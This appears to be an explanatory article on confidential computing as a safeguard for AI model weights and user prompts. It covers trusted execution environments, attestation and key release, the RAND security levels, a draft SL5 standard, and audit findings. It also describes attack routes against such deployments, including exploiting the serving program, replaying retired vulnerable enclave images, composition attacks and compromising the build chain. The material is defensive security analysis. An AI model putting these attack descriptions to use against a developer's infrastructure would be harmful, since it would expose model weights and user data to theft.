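# Confidential computing as a safeguard for deployed AI models

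## How confidential computing protects a running AI model

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The program runs in an isolated part of the machine, and the processor prevents even the machine's owners and administrators from reading the program's memory. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which a remote user can check before sending the program anything secret. AI developers and cloud companies use confidential computing to stop anyone from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it. They also use it to keep users' prompts private from the company whose machines process them.

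### What ordinary encryption leaves open

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a running program. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine, but that encryption doesn't protect data in use, because a program has to decrypt data before working on it.

A server that answers a prompt repeatedly multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights, and it needs the actual values of both. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers (homomorphic encryption) exist. But according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, they are not yet mature enough for inference, the running of a trained model, at the scale and speed it needs. So the server decrypts the weights when it loads them, and they stay readable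 in its memory for as long as the service is up. Prompts and answers pass through the same memory. In a data centre, the model usually runs in a virtual machine. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can ordinarily read the memory of every one of them, and so can an administrator who controls the host or an intruder who has taken it over.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties with a stake in that memory. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to keep the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner sends the prompts and wants to keep them and the answers from the other two. The service provider runs the machines and wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot see their secrets. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds a risk to the provider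 itself, which is that software a customer installs may be malicious and try to break out onto the host.

Without confidential computing, a developer can keep a model's weights private by serving it through an online interface, but customers must then send the developer their data. Customers can keep their data private by running an open-weight model themselves, but only if the developer has released the weights. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for this, markets confidential computing as a way to run a proprietary model on the customer's premises without letting the customer copy it or the developer see what the customer asks.

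### The trusted execution environment

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment, or TEE (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). A TEE is an isolated part of a machine whose memory the operating system, hypervisor and operator should not be able to read or alter.

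Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE. Nothing else on the machine, including the operating system's kernel, can access the TEE's memory. Breakpoints, traces, performance counters and other debugging tools do not work inside it, since they would give an operator another way to monitor or alter the program. The TEE can also produce a signed document showing that it runs the expected code. The Consortium's list is slightly different, consisting of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. It says that TEEs often provide the signed document, though its definition of confidential computing requires one. A TEE without that document might still protect its contents, but a remote user could not distinguish it from an ordinary server.

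The protection has to be in hardware because the layers below any layer of software can override it. For instance, a kernel module that isolates one process doesn't help if an administrator can load a second module that disables the first.

Memory encryption provides most of the isolation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's system by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes how it works. The processor gives each protected virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller, on the same chip as the processor, encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor never holds the key, so an administrator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. The data are unencrypted inside the processor, where hardware access rules keep other software from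 reaching them.

A TEE can enclose a single process, as Intel's older SGX technology does, or a whole virtual machine, as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do. The second kind, a confidential virtual machine (CVM), is the usual choice for AI because existing model-serving software runs in it without changes. The drawback is that everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system, becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For a model server, the TCB consists of the CPU and GPU with their firmware, the guest operating system, the drivers and the serving program. The TCB excludes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the host's administrators.

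NVIDIA's documentation describes how the trust boundary can be drawn around a single container, a virtual machine, or an entire dedicated host. With a dedicated host, the owner of the building and the machines stays outside the boundary, but the tenant has to trust its own host software and administrators.

### Attestation

In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which hardware, firmware and software are running. *RFC 9334*, the attestation architecture published by the internet standards body IETF, defines three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to interact with the attester. For an AI model, the attester is the machine that will run it, and the relying party is whoever controls the key to the weights.

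The evidence consists mainly of measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. In the exchange that the Consortium sketches, the verifier sends a fresh random challenge, and the trusted hardware component gathers its measurements and signs them together with the challenge. The verifier then checks the signature, compares the measurements with reference values it considers good, and confirms that the reply contains its challenge. This last check prevents an attacker from reusing an earlier valid reply.

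The signature is made with an attestation key that the hardware keeps secret, and the key's certificate can be traced to the manufacturer. Attestation depends on that secrecy, because anyone who extracted the key could sign false evidence about any machine.

Attestation is also limited because it usually covers only what the hardware measured at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by a company that sells a confidential version of the Kubernetes server-management system, gives an example. The company sets its security boundary around a whole server node. Many containers may start on that node after boot, and two that run different code on the same node image produce the same attestation. A key service that checked only launch measurements would release one container's secrets to any other. To prevent this, the company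 had to create a separate identity for each workload.

Attestation is also how a system recovers when someone finds a flaw in the TCB. The vendor ships an update, new evidence shows that the machine has installed it, and verifiers stop accepting the old values. The last step needs care, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service still accepts the measurements of a retired, vulnerable TEE program, attackers can run that version again and break into it.

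### The path of a weight file

Suppose a developer wants to serve its model from someone else's data centre. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the order of events, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design adds much of the cryptographic detail.

The developer first encrypts the weight file, commonly with envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key encrypts the first. The second key stays inside a key management service (KMS), which performs operations with the key but does not release it. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies it cannot read the weights, but could keep the copy and decrypt it later if a key leaks or the cipher is broken.

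The developer also builds the disk image that the virtual machine starts from. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* recommends that the image contain only the serving program, the attestation client, start-up logic, GPU libraries, certificates and health checks, with remote login disabled. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the image contains no secrets, because it is normally unencrypted and the host could inspect it.

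The data centre operator now launches the virtual machine. As it boots, the system measures the bootloader, kernel, drivers, serving program and any security-relevant configuration in turn. If the operator has substituted a modified kernel, the measurements change. A legitimate update from the developer also changes them, so the developer must record and approve the new values before the production keys become available again.

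The GPU has its own boot process, which Gu and colleagues reconstructed on NVIDIA's H100 by intercepting the traffic between the driver and the hardware. The chip accepts only firmware validly signed by a trusted authority. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at manufacture, and the GPU derives its attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses the attestation key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. The verifier compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. During the boot, the GPU and the driver inside the CVM agree on a shared master secret, from which they derive the keys for all later traffic between them.

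Once the CPU and GPU sides of the machine are both running, the verifier issues its challenge. A client inside the CVM collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, along with measurements of the guest software, all tied to that challenge, and sends them to the verifier. The verifier rejects the machine if the evidence is stale, the firmware or software measurements don't match the expected values, a security feature is disabled, or the GPU is not in an approved state.

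The key management service (KMS) waits until attestation has passed before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Every message to and from the TEE travels through the untrusted host, so the TEE generates a fresh key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory and puts the public key in the attestation document before the hardware signs it. The KMS checks the document, encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends back the result. The host can see the reply but can't decrypt it, and if it substitutes its own public key, the document's signature no longer matches. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation support in Amazon KMS* describes this process in Amazon's cloud, where the service answers an attested request with ciphertext that only the private key inside the requesting machine can decrypt. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, also holds that systems should tie decryption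 to attestation cryptographically, and adds that the field lacks mature software for doing so.

The CVM decrypts the weights in its own memory and must then send them to the GPU over PCIe, a standard connection inside the server that lies outside the protected boundary. The driver therefore encrypts the weights again, with a key derived from the shared secret, and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has tampered with it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Each channel keeps a counter, so a host that replays an old message gets an error. Gu and colleagues counted 32 separate keys for the H100's copy engines alone, four for each of eight engines. When a model runs across several GPUs, newer systems also encrypt the NVLink connections between them, as *Benchmarking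 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes for NVIDIA's B200.

The weights must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the chip to compute with them, so a firewall keeps the host from reading them. Gu and colleagues tested one part of this firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of control registers that an H100 exposes to its host, making about four million reads with protection off and as many with it on. The share of fields that returned real values was 7.94% with protection off and 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. With protection on, 99.78% of fields returned zero and 0.19% returned an error code. NVIDIA does not document what the registers that stayed readable do, and the researchers asked it to.

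The service accepts its first request only at this point. The prompt arrives over an encrypted web connection and reaches the GPU by the same kind of route as the weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can access plaintext weights, prompts, responses or intermediate results to lie within the attested boundary. This includes the KV cache, which stores data the model has computed from the text processed so far. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

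The strength of this procedure depends largely on who controls the KMS. The cloud provider's own KMS is the convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can then edit the release policy, grant themselves access and decrypt the weights outside any TEE. Running the KMS on the developer's own machines removes that danger but makes the developer responsible for protecting the keys and validating attestation documents correctly. The third option Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is to put the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never exists anywhere else. They interpret the two highest security levels for weights defined by the research institute RAND as in effect requiring this option. It is also the most awkward to build, since some TEEs have no persistent storage for keeping a key across restarts.

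### Two ways to include an accelerator

The path above relies on a GPU with its own confidential-computing features. GPUs and other accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, are physically separate from the CPU, and designers can bring them inside the boundary in two ways.

The first is native support, in which the accelerator receives encrypted data, decrypts it in its private memory, encrypts its output, disables its debugging features and attests to its own state. In principle, the accelerator could do this alone. The key service would release the key directly to it, and the CPU would pass along ciphertext that it cannot read. NVIDIA's system is also native but uses two TEEs. The CVM decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, whose protection cannot operate without a CVM. This makes the CVM part of the GPU's TCB, and Gu and colleagues point out that whoever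 breaks into the CVM has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

The second way, attachment, treats the accelerator as an extension of the TEE on the CPU. It applies when the accelerator has no confidential-computing features or the operator leaves them off. Hardware rules in the CPU or hypervisor may ensure that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, or the boundary may include the whole virtual machine and its attached accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is not completely secure, because data travel unencrypted between the CPU and accelerator. The accelerator also needs some isolation and a way to switch off its debugging features. Attachment matters mainly because many accelerators in use don't support a better method.

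### Protecting the model and protecting the data

The weights and the prompts reach the same memory by different routes, and a system may protect one without protecting the other.

If a service protects only the model, it releases the weight key to an attested TEE, as described above, but the user's encrypted connection ends at the provider's front end. The front end decrypts the prompt and passes it to the TEE, so anybody with access to the front end can read the conversation, although nobody at the provider can read the weights. A service can also protect only the user's data. A company that serves an open-weight model has no weights to hide, and can use a TEE solely to prevent itself from reading its customers' prompts. The user's software requests an attestation document from the TEE, validates it, and encrypts the prompt with the public key in the document, so that the prompt stays encrypted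 until it is inside the TEE.

Some deployments aim to protect both the model's weights and users' data. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists one by Dell and SpaceXAI for proprietary weights and enterprise data on customers' premises, and another by Deepgram and Fortanix for a speech model and the recordings it processes.

The model owner generally writes or approves the program in the TEE and knows what it does, whereas the data owner sees only a hash. A matching hash establishes that the machine runs the agreed program, but that program could still write every prompt to a log. To verify for themselves that it does not, data owners need to inspect the source code or rely on someone who has, and they need to know that the running program was built from that source. To establish the link between source and program, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which several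 parties compile the same source independently and check that they get identical files. Without such an audit, the data may still be safe, but data owners have to take the model owner's word for it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assumes that most commercial parties will settle for signed software, measured builds and agreed logging rules, and reserves source review for sensitive cases.

### The standard threat model

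A threat model describes the attackers a system is supposed to withstand. In confidential computing, the attacker is assumed to control everything outside the TEE. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs, the attacker may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices. He can watch and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, load other firmware onto the GPU, move it from one virtual machine to another or unplug it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights to what the attacker controls. They also assume that each of the three parties treats the other two as attackers, so a curious cloud employee and a foreign intruder with that employee's password count as the same kind of attacker.

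According to the Consortium, confidential computing aims only to make it uneconomic for a machine's operator to get at the data, and states and some academic researchers may weigh the cost differently. Vendors exclude at least the more sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models. NVIDIA also excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing, access patterns or other by-products of a computation. Even a TEE that works as designed can't protect against an exploitable bug in the serving software inside it, an application that logs data it shouldn't, or a corrupt administrator of the key service.

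Confidential computing does not guarantee availability. The operator can cut the power, block the network or decline to start the virtual machine. *Confidential Computing*, a comparison of four vendors' designs by Bertani et al., found that all four treat denial of service against the protected machine as out of scope. A model owner can accept this, since shutting down the machine does not give the operator the weights. But a hospital that depends on the model's answers has to secure its supply by other means, such as a contract or a second provider.

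## The case for making it a requirement for valuable models

The case for a requirement is that developers cannot recall stolen model weights and that the best-equipped thieves will eventually break into the computers around the model. If both claims are true, those computers should never be able to read the weights of a dangerous or very valuable model. Confidential computing is the practical way to prevent this while the model is answering requests. Most of the argument comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, and from a draft standard that builds on it.

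### What a thief gains, and which thieves to expect

RAND singles out the weights because they embody the expensive parts of developing a model, which are computing power, data and improvements in method. Its report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief doesn't pay these costs, but needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and machines to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). He can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

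The weights are also easier to guard than a model's other secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few jobs require reading all of them. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many employees need to know it.

RAND limits the argument to models whose weights are critical to secure, and it sees no value in guarding particular copies of weights that a developer has already published. It expects that developers may one day match the measures to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

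The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to establish which attacks a developer should expect, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack qualified if the team found evidence that someone had carried it out, if several experts attested to non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. The attacks include exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords, wiretapping, bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then rated how feasible each attack is for five grades of attacker. Eight of the 38 look out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

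Each of RAND's five security levels describes the protection needed against attackers of the corresponding grade and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Storage only on servers, keys in a key management system |
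| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies on dedicated machines, interfaces that hinder copying |
| SL4 | Operations that leading state-backed groups can mount more than 100 times a year | Confidential computing, isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network or in sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

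RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4 because at that level it no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware where security depends on them. State attackers hold stocks of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Even heavily scrutinised software contains such flaws. Researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt its connections. A state also spreads the cost of finding a flaw over many operations, so using it against any one target costs less than developing it did. A defender who expects such attackers has to assume that they can take over the host's operating system or hypervisor, and has to put the weights where neither can read them.

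The experts disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 should contain. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Confidential computing was one of only two points that drew what RAND calls "overwhelming agreement". The experts judged that implementing it correctly would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. This is expert judgement, not a measurement of thefts prevented, but it carries some weight because they agreed on so little else at these levels.

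### Three conditions for the trusted execution environment

RAND sets three conditions for meeting its SL4 benchmark with confidential computing. Turning on a confidential-computing mode is not enough, because the technology has many uses and only some configurations keep the weights secret.

The TEE must protect against physical attack. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the server could try to extract the weights or keys directly from the hardware. RAND noted in 2024 that the confidential-computing features of GPUs had no such protection.

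The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights, and nothing outside the TEE may store a copy of that key. This rules out the more common arrangement, in which an outside service holds the key.

The TEE must run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed. The code may decrypt the weights, run the model and return its response, but it must have no way to output the weights, the key or anything else that the model did not directly produce. This is hard to guarantee because code can leak the weights while looking harmless. RAND describes two such functions. One returns a single weight on request, so a caller could collect all of them one at a time. The other lets an engineer run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's output during training) and returns the score, from which the engineer can work out the weights.

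Together, the second and third conditions also protect the weights from the developer's own employees. Insiders are a threat from SL3 upwards, and RAND's experts generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply the same reasoning to training. If the model is trained outside a TEE, a readable copy of the weights exists before the protected service starts. For models that need SL4 or SL5, they suggest that the developer either train the model inside a TEE or harden the training servers and destroy the readable copy once the encrypted one is in place.

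At SL5, RAND goes further and recommends that the industry develop a new kind of device for serving models. It would resemble a hardware security module, a sealed unit that banks and certificate authorities use to perform operations with a key without releasing it. The new device would hold the weights as well as their key, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It would support only fine-tuning and inference, and its circuitry would enforce those limits along with its signed code. RAND expected every production deployment at SL5 to use such devices, including deployments on customers' premises, but knew of none in existence.

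The SL4 benchmark lists confidential computing with the qualification "when available". On a strict reading, no developer has to use it until some TEE meets all three conditions, and in 2024 no GPU met the first. A developer could also read it as a duty to use whatever exists and add the missing protections as they become available. The second reading is closer to RAND's explanation that it included an immature technology because the experts agreed so strongly on its importance.

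### What the SL5 standard asks of chips

If the hardware doesn't meet the conditions, somebody has to persuade the chip makers to change it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its acknowledgements include the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, but the draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement.

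Proponents of the requirement want to protect models against an operation comparable to a thousand experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. They foresee confidential computing being used mainly at an AI company that is close to automating its own research. They argue that by then a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for serving customers, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal it.

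Thiergart and colleagues don't expect companies to run at SL5 now. They want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers only measures that have to be started early because they take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, hardware procurement and staff vetting. Security features in chips, for example, take years to develop, and a customer can influence a chip's design only while the maker is still working out its architecture.

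The draft asks for five features in AI accelerators:

- a built-in root of trust, which stores keys where the host cannot reach them, gives the chip an identity that nobody can forge, and signs attestations
- memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls, so that the host cannot override it
- encryption of all data that travels between accelerators
- tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where data must be readable during computation
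- a check that every program has a valid signature before it runs, covering the small routines that make up a model's computation as well as the firmware

The accelerator must cut off the host's access to its memory before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting the results before it restores that access. Accelerators that share a model must authenticate one another without relying on the host as an intermediary. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of chips to confirm that the host cannot read their protected memory, that their attestations are valid, and that they reject unsigned firmware.

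The signature check addresses a danger that goes beyond RAND's third condition. An attacker who controls the host may be unable to run their own code on the accelerator, but might still extract secrets by running approved operations in a chosen order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find no defense against it in current commercial products. They see promise in two remedies. One is to have firmware verify the sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also excludes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The other is to combine many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these do not leak data, alone or in combination. This would not need the chip maker's help but could complicate the developer's software.

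NVIDIA's Blackwell generation falls short of this list in at least two ways. Its memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE on the CPU, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attack, so the gap RAND reported in 2024 was still open when Thiergart and colleagues wrote.

The draft is less directly useful for public services than its title suggests, because it prohibits any connection between an SL5 network and the outside world. It therefore covers training, research and internal use. A company that wants to sell access to a model at this level would still need something like RAND's sealed devices.

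Neither document binds a developer. RAND describes its benchmarks as informational, and neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, so that organisations already using the catalogue can adopt it easily. A requirement here means one that a company imposes on itself, for instance by promising in its safety policy that models above some capability level will have SL4 protection. RAND wrote the levels partly for such policies, which at the time described the attackers a model should withstand but had no concrete plans for the security measures.

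### Attacks that fail if the hardware works

If the isolation and attestation work as the manufacturers intend, and the developer has written the serving program and the key-release policy correctly, confidential computing should stop five kinds of thief. Other measures would provide much of the protection against two of them anyway, but confidential computing is hard to replace against the other three.

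A thief who steals a disk or storage bucket gets the encrypted weight file and perhaps the virtual machine's disk image. He can't decrypt the weights, because the key service releases the key only to an attested TEE, which he doesn't have. Ordinary encryption, which RAND already requires at SL2, would also stop him. Confidential computing adds protection only if he goes on to break into the server that uses the file.

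An attacker can rent a virtual machine in the same cloud as the model and land on the same physical server. He may also have an exploit that lets him escape from his virtual machine into the hypervisor or into a neighbouring virtual machine. He still cannot read the model's memory, because the processor encrypts it with a key that belongs only to the model's virtual machine. Developers can also avoid the problem by renting whole machines, as RAND asks from SL3 upwards, so confidential computing matters more to those who share hardware to save money.

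An attacker who has remotely compromised the hypervisor controls the host software, so renting a whole machine doesn't stop him. He can copy the virtual machine's memory and record its traffic with the GPU, but he gets only ciphertext. He can also try to impersonate the key service, since every message from the TEE passes through software he controls. That attempt fails only if the program inside the TEE properly checks the service's certificate, so this part of the defence depends on ordinary software engineering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call interception of this connection potentially devastating.

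**A dishonest cloud administrator** has everything the previous attacker has, plus a legitimate password and time to prepare. RAND lists several ways a foreign intelligence service could acquire such a person, including bribery, extortion and placing its own candidate in the job. Suppose he alters the serving program so that it writes the weights to disk. When he starts the altered version, its measurements no longer match, so the key service does not release the key. If he starts the genuine program in debug mode, which would let him watch it run, the attestation shows this and a properly written policy rejects it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a system which decrypts weights in debug mode would probably let someone decrypt them outside the TEE too. The administrator's remaining route is the key service itself, so the developer has to keep it outside the provider's control.

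A cloud provider can also restrict its administrators without giving customers a way to check. AWS, for example, designed its Nitro servers so that its operators cannot access customers' data, wrote this into its terms of service and had an outside firm review the design. Attestation lets the developer verify such restrictions for itself, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe is otherwise difficult for outsiders.

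**A customer who hosts the model** owns the building, the network and the server, holds the encrypted weights and the disk image, and is entitled to query the model. This customer still fails at the same steps as the cloud administrator. NVIDIA's reference architecture for this case gives the model provider exclusive control of the weights and source code, while the customer controls which inputs enter, where the outputs go and what the system may log. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer does not receive unencrypted weights, model keys or model internals.

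The clearest commercial appeal of a requirement is that developers could sell to customers who run models on their own servers, without having to trust them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a related use, in which a developer places models in small data centres close to users to reduce delays, again without having to trust the operators. But a customer who owns the server can also take it apart at leisure, so RAND's condition on physical protection matters most against this kind of attacker.

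### Services in use, and what they protect

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list confidential-computing products from the three largest cloud companies: Nitro Enclaves at AWS, Confidential VMs and Confidential Space at Google, and Confidential VMs at Microsoft's Azure. A developer can build a protected service from these components, but their availability does not show that any particular AI model runs inside such a service.

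Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a finished service called Model Vault, which gives a business customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. On 16 September 2026 it introduced an encrypted version, and it promises that neither Cohere nor the cloud operator ever sees prompts or responses in readable form. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential-computing mode. Before encrypting a prompt, the customer's software checks an attestation covering both the CPU and the GPU. The response is encrypted in the same way, according to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*.

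The choice of processor matters to a customer who needs to prove to an auditor that this check took place. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service signs the record. On AMD machines, a Cohere program running in the customer's environment creates the record and signs it with a temporary key, and Cohere acknowledges that a third party cannot verify the record afterwards.

In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) connects the launch with a dispute over what data AI companies keep. He cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data-retention policy. Cohere told him that the encrypted version costs no more than the standard one, and that it plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. Until then, customers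 depend on Cohere's assurances about what the software does with their prompts. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens at every request or only when the machine starts, although a Cohere director told him that every inference returns an attestation report.

All of this protects the customer's data. Cohere's weights pass through the same protected memory, so the cloud operator should be unable to read them there, but Cohere's promise concerns prompts and responses. Cohere has to convince customers that it cannot see their data, whereas RAND wants assurance that nobody, including the developer's own staff, can extract the model. A service could fully meet the first aim while the company kept a readable copy of the weights on another server.

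Most deployments that use confidential computing to protect weights are on-premises, such as the arrangements NVIDIA lists between Dell and SpaceXAI and between Deepgram and Fortanix. These developers already have a business reason to use the technology, because it guards their weights against the customer hosting the model. The argument for an outside requirement is strongest for a developer that serves its best model from its own data centres, since it has no such customer to guard against and a theft would harm the public as well as the company.

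Cohere now sells confidential computing for language models at its ordinary price, which weakens a 2024 objection that the technology was not ready for production on GPUs. However, the service does not meet RAND's first condition, because Cohere's *Security Model* does not cover attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware, such as measuring a chip's power use or probing it directly.

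## The case for treating it as one layer among several

Even a TEE with no hardware flaws would leave many ways to steal or misuse a model. People write the program that runs inside the TEE, build its disk image, look after the other copies of the weights and decide who may change the key-release policy. A mistake in any of these tasks can give an attacker access that the hardware would otherwise block. A TEE also doesn't prevent harm done through the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. This argument comes mostly from people who build or audit such systems and recommend confidential computing alongside other defences. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited a confidential AI service for WhatsApp, writes that TEEs "aren't a silver bullet".

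### Inherited and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks by source. Systemic risks come with the platform a service runs on. They include flaws in processor or accelerator isolation, malicious parts planted at a supplier, a breakthrough against one of the ciphers, and theft of the keys used to sign attestations. Introduced risks come from whoever designs, builds and configures the service, and they exist even if every purchased component is secure.

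A developer can do little about systemic risks except follow reports of new flaws and install patches quickly, although RAND recommends that developers at SL5 also employ a team to search for unknown flaws in these components. Ordinary security work, such as design reviews and exercises in which hired attackers try to break in, reduces introduced risks. The boundary is a little blurred, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic count a key service that checks attestation signatures incorrectly as a systemic risk, but a developer who wrote its own key service would have introduced the mistake itself. The distinction still helps developers decide where to spend money, because better chips reduce only the systemic risks.

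### Mistakes in the serving program and the release policy

The program inside the TEE has to read data that an attacker may have written. Users write the prompts, and whoever controls the host can tamper with the weight file, network address lookups and replies that appear to come from the key service. Suppose the program reserves 1,000 bytes for a field in one of these inputs and an attacker sends 5,000. If the program is badly written, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the attacker may be able to arrange the bytes so that the processor executes them as instructions. The attacker's code then runs inside the TEE, where the weights are in plaintext. The attestation remains valid because it covers the program as it was at launch. The isolation may also help hide the attack, since security tools on the host cannot see into the TEE.

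The serving program also depends on other people's code, including an operating system kernel, container software and libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them can have the same effect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an empty container image, add only the libraries the program needs and close every unused port. They also recommend a short, current list of the services the program may contact. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CVM does not by itself restrict network traffic or disk writes. Without such a list, a hijacked program could send the weights anywhere, though RAND's hardware limit on the rate of output would slow the transfer.

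Debug mode, which lets an operator watch the program run, is harmless only if the key service does not release the production key to a TEE in that mode. An engineer could loosen the key-release policy to diagnose a fault and then forget to restore it.

**Retired images** remain dangerous after a patch if the key service still accepts them. Suppose version 1 of the serving program has a bug and the developer replaces it with version 2. During the changeover, the key service accepts the measurements of both versions to keep the service running. If nobody later deletes the entry for version 1, an attacker who controls a host can start that version on genuine hardware. Its attestation is accurate, so the key service releases the key. The attacker then exploits the bug, which may be public by now, and reads the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".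 The defence is to delete the old measurements, but the developer then can't return to version 1 if version 2 fails.

The audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing give some idea of how many such mistakes a well-funded team can make. The service lets users send messages to a language model that Meta runs inside TEEs, for example to have the messages summarised. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high-severity. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), those eight could have let attackers bypass the service's privacy guarantees.

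One of the 28 concerned configuration files that the system loaded after it had taken its measurements. The files contained environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Some such settings tell a system to load extra code, so a host that altered the files could run its own code in the TEE without changing the measurements. Another finding was that the attestation had no guarantee of freshness, the protection against replaying an old reply. heise online's *Writing Help* reports three more problems from the audits:

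- The attestation was not tied to processors under Meta's control, so an attacker could have used a compromised AMD chip elsewhere to impersonate the service.
- The system initially made no security checks on the NVIDIA GPUs.
- The protected virtual machines had unnecessary network interfaces, through which a compromised host could have extracted data. The security firm NCC Group (2025) found this one in a separate audit.

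Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch. These findings come from one service that protects messages rather than weights, so they do not give an error rate for model servers. But a service that protects weights relies on the same measurements, attestation checks and network rules. The audits also support the claim that developers can find and remove introduced risks before an attacker finds them.

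### The build chain

A matching measurement shows that the machine runs the file the developer approved, but not that the file does what the developer's engineers wrote. An attacker who breaks into the server that compiles the serving program can add a few instructions that send out the weights. The source code stays clean, so reviewers find nothing. The developer then measures the finished image, records the result as the approved value and configures the key service to accept it. From then on, every attestation succeeds, and the hardware protects the attacker's code along with everything else in the TEE.

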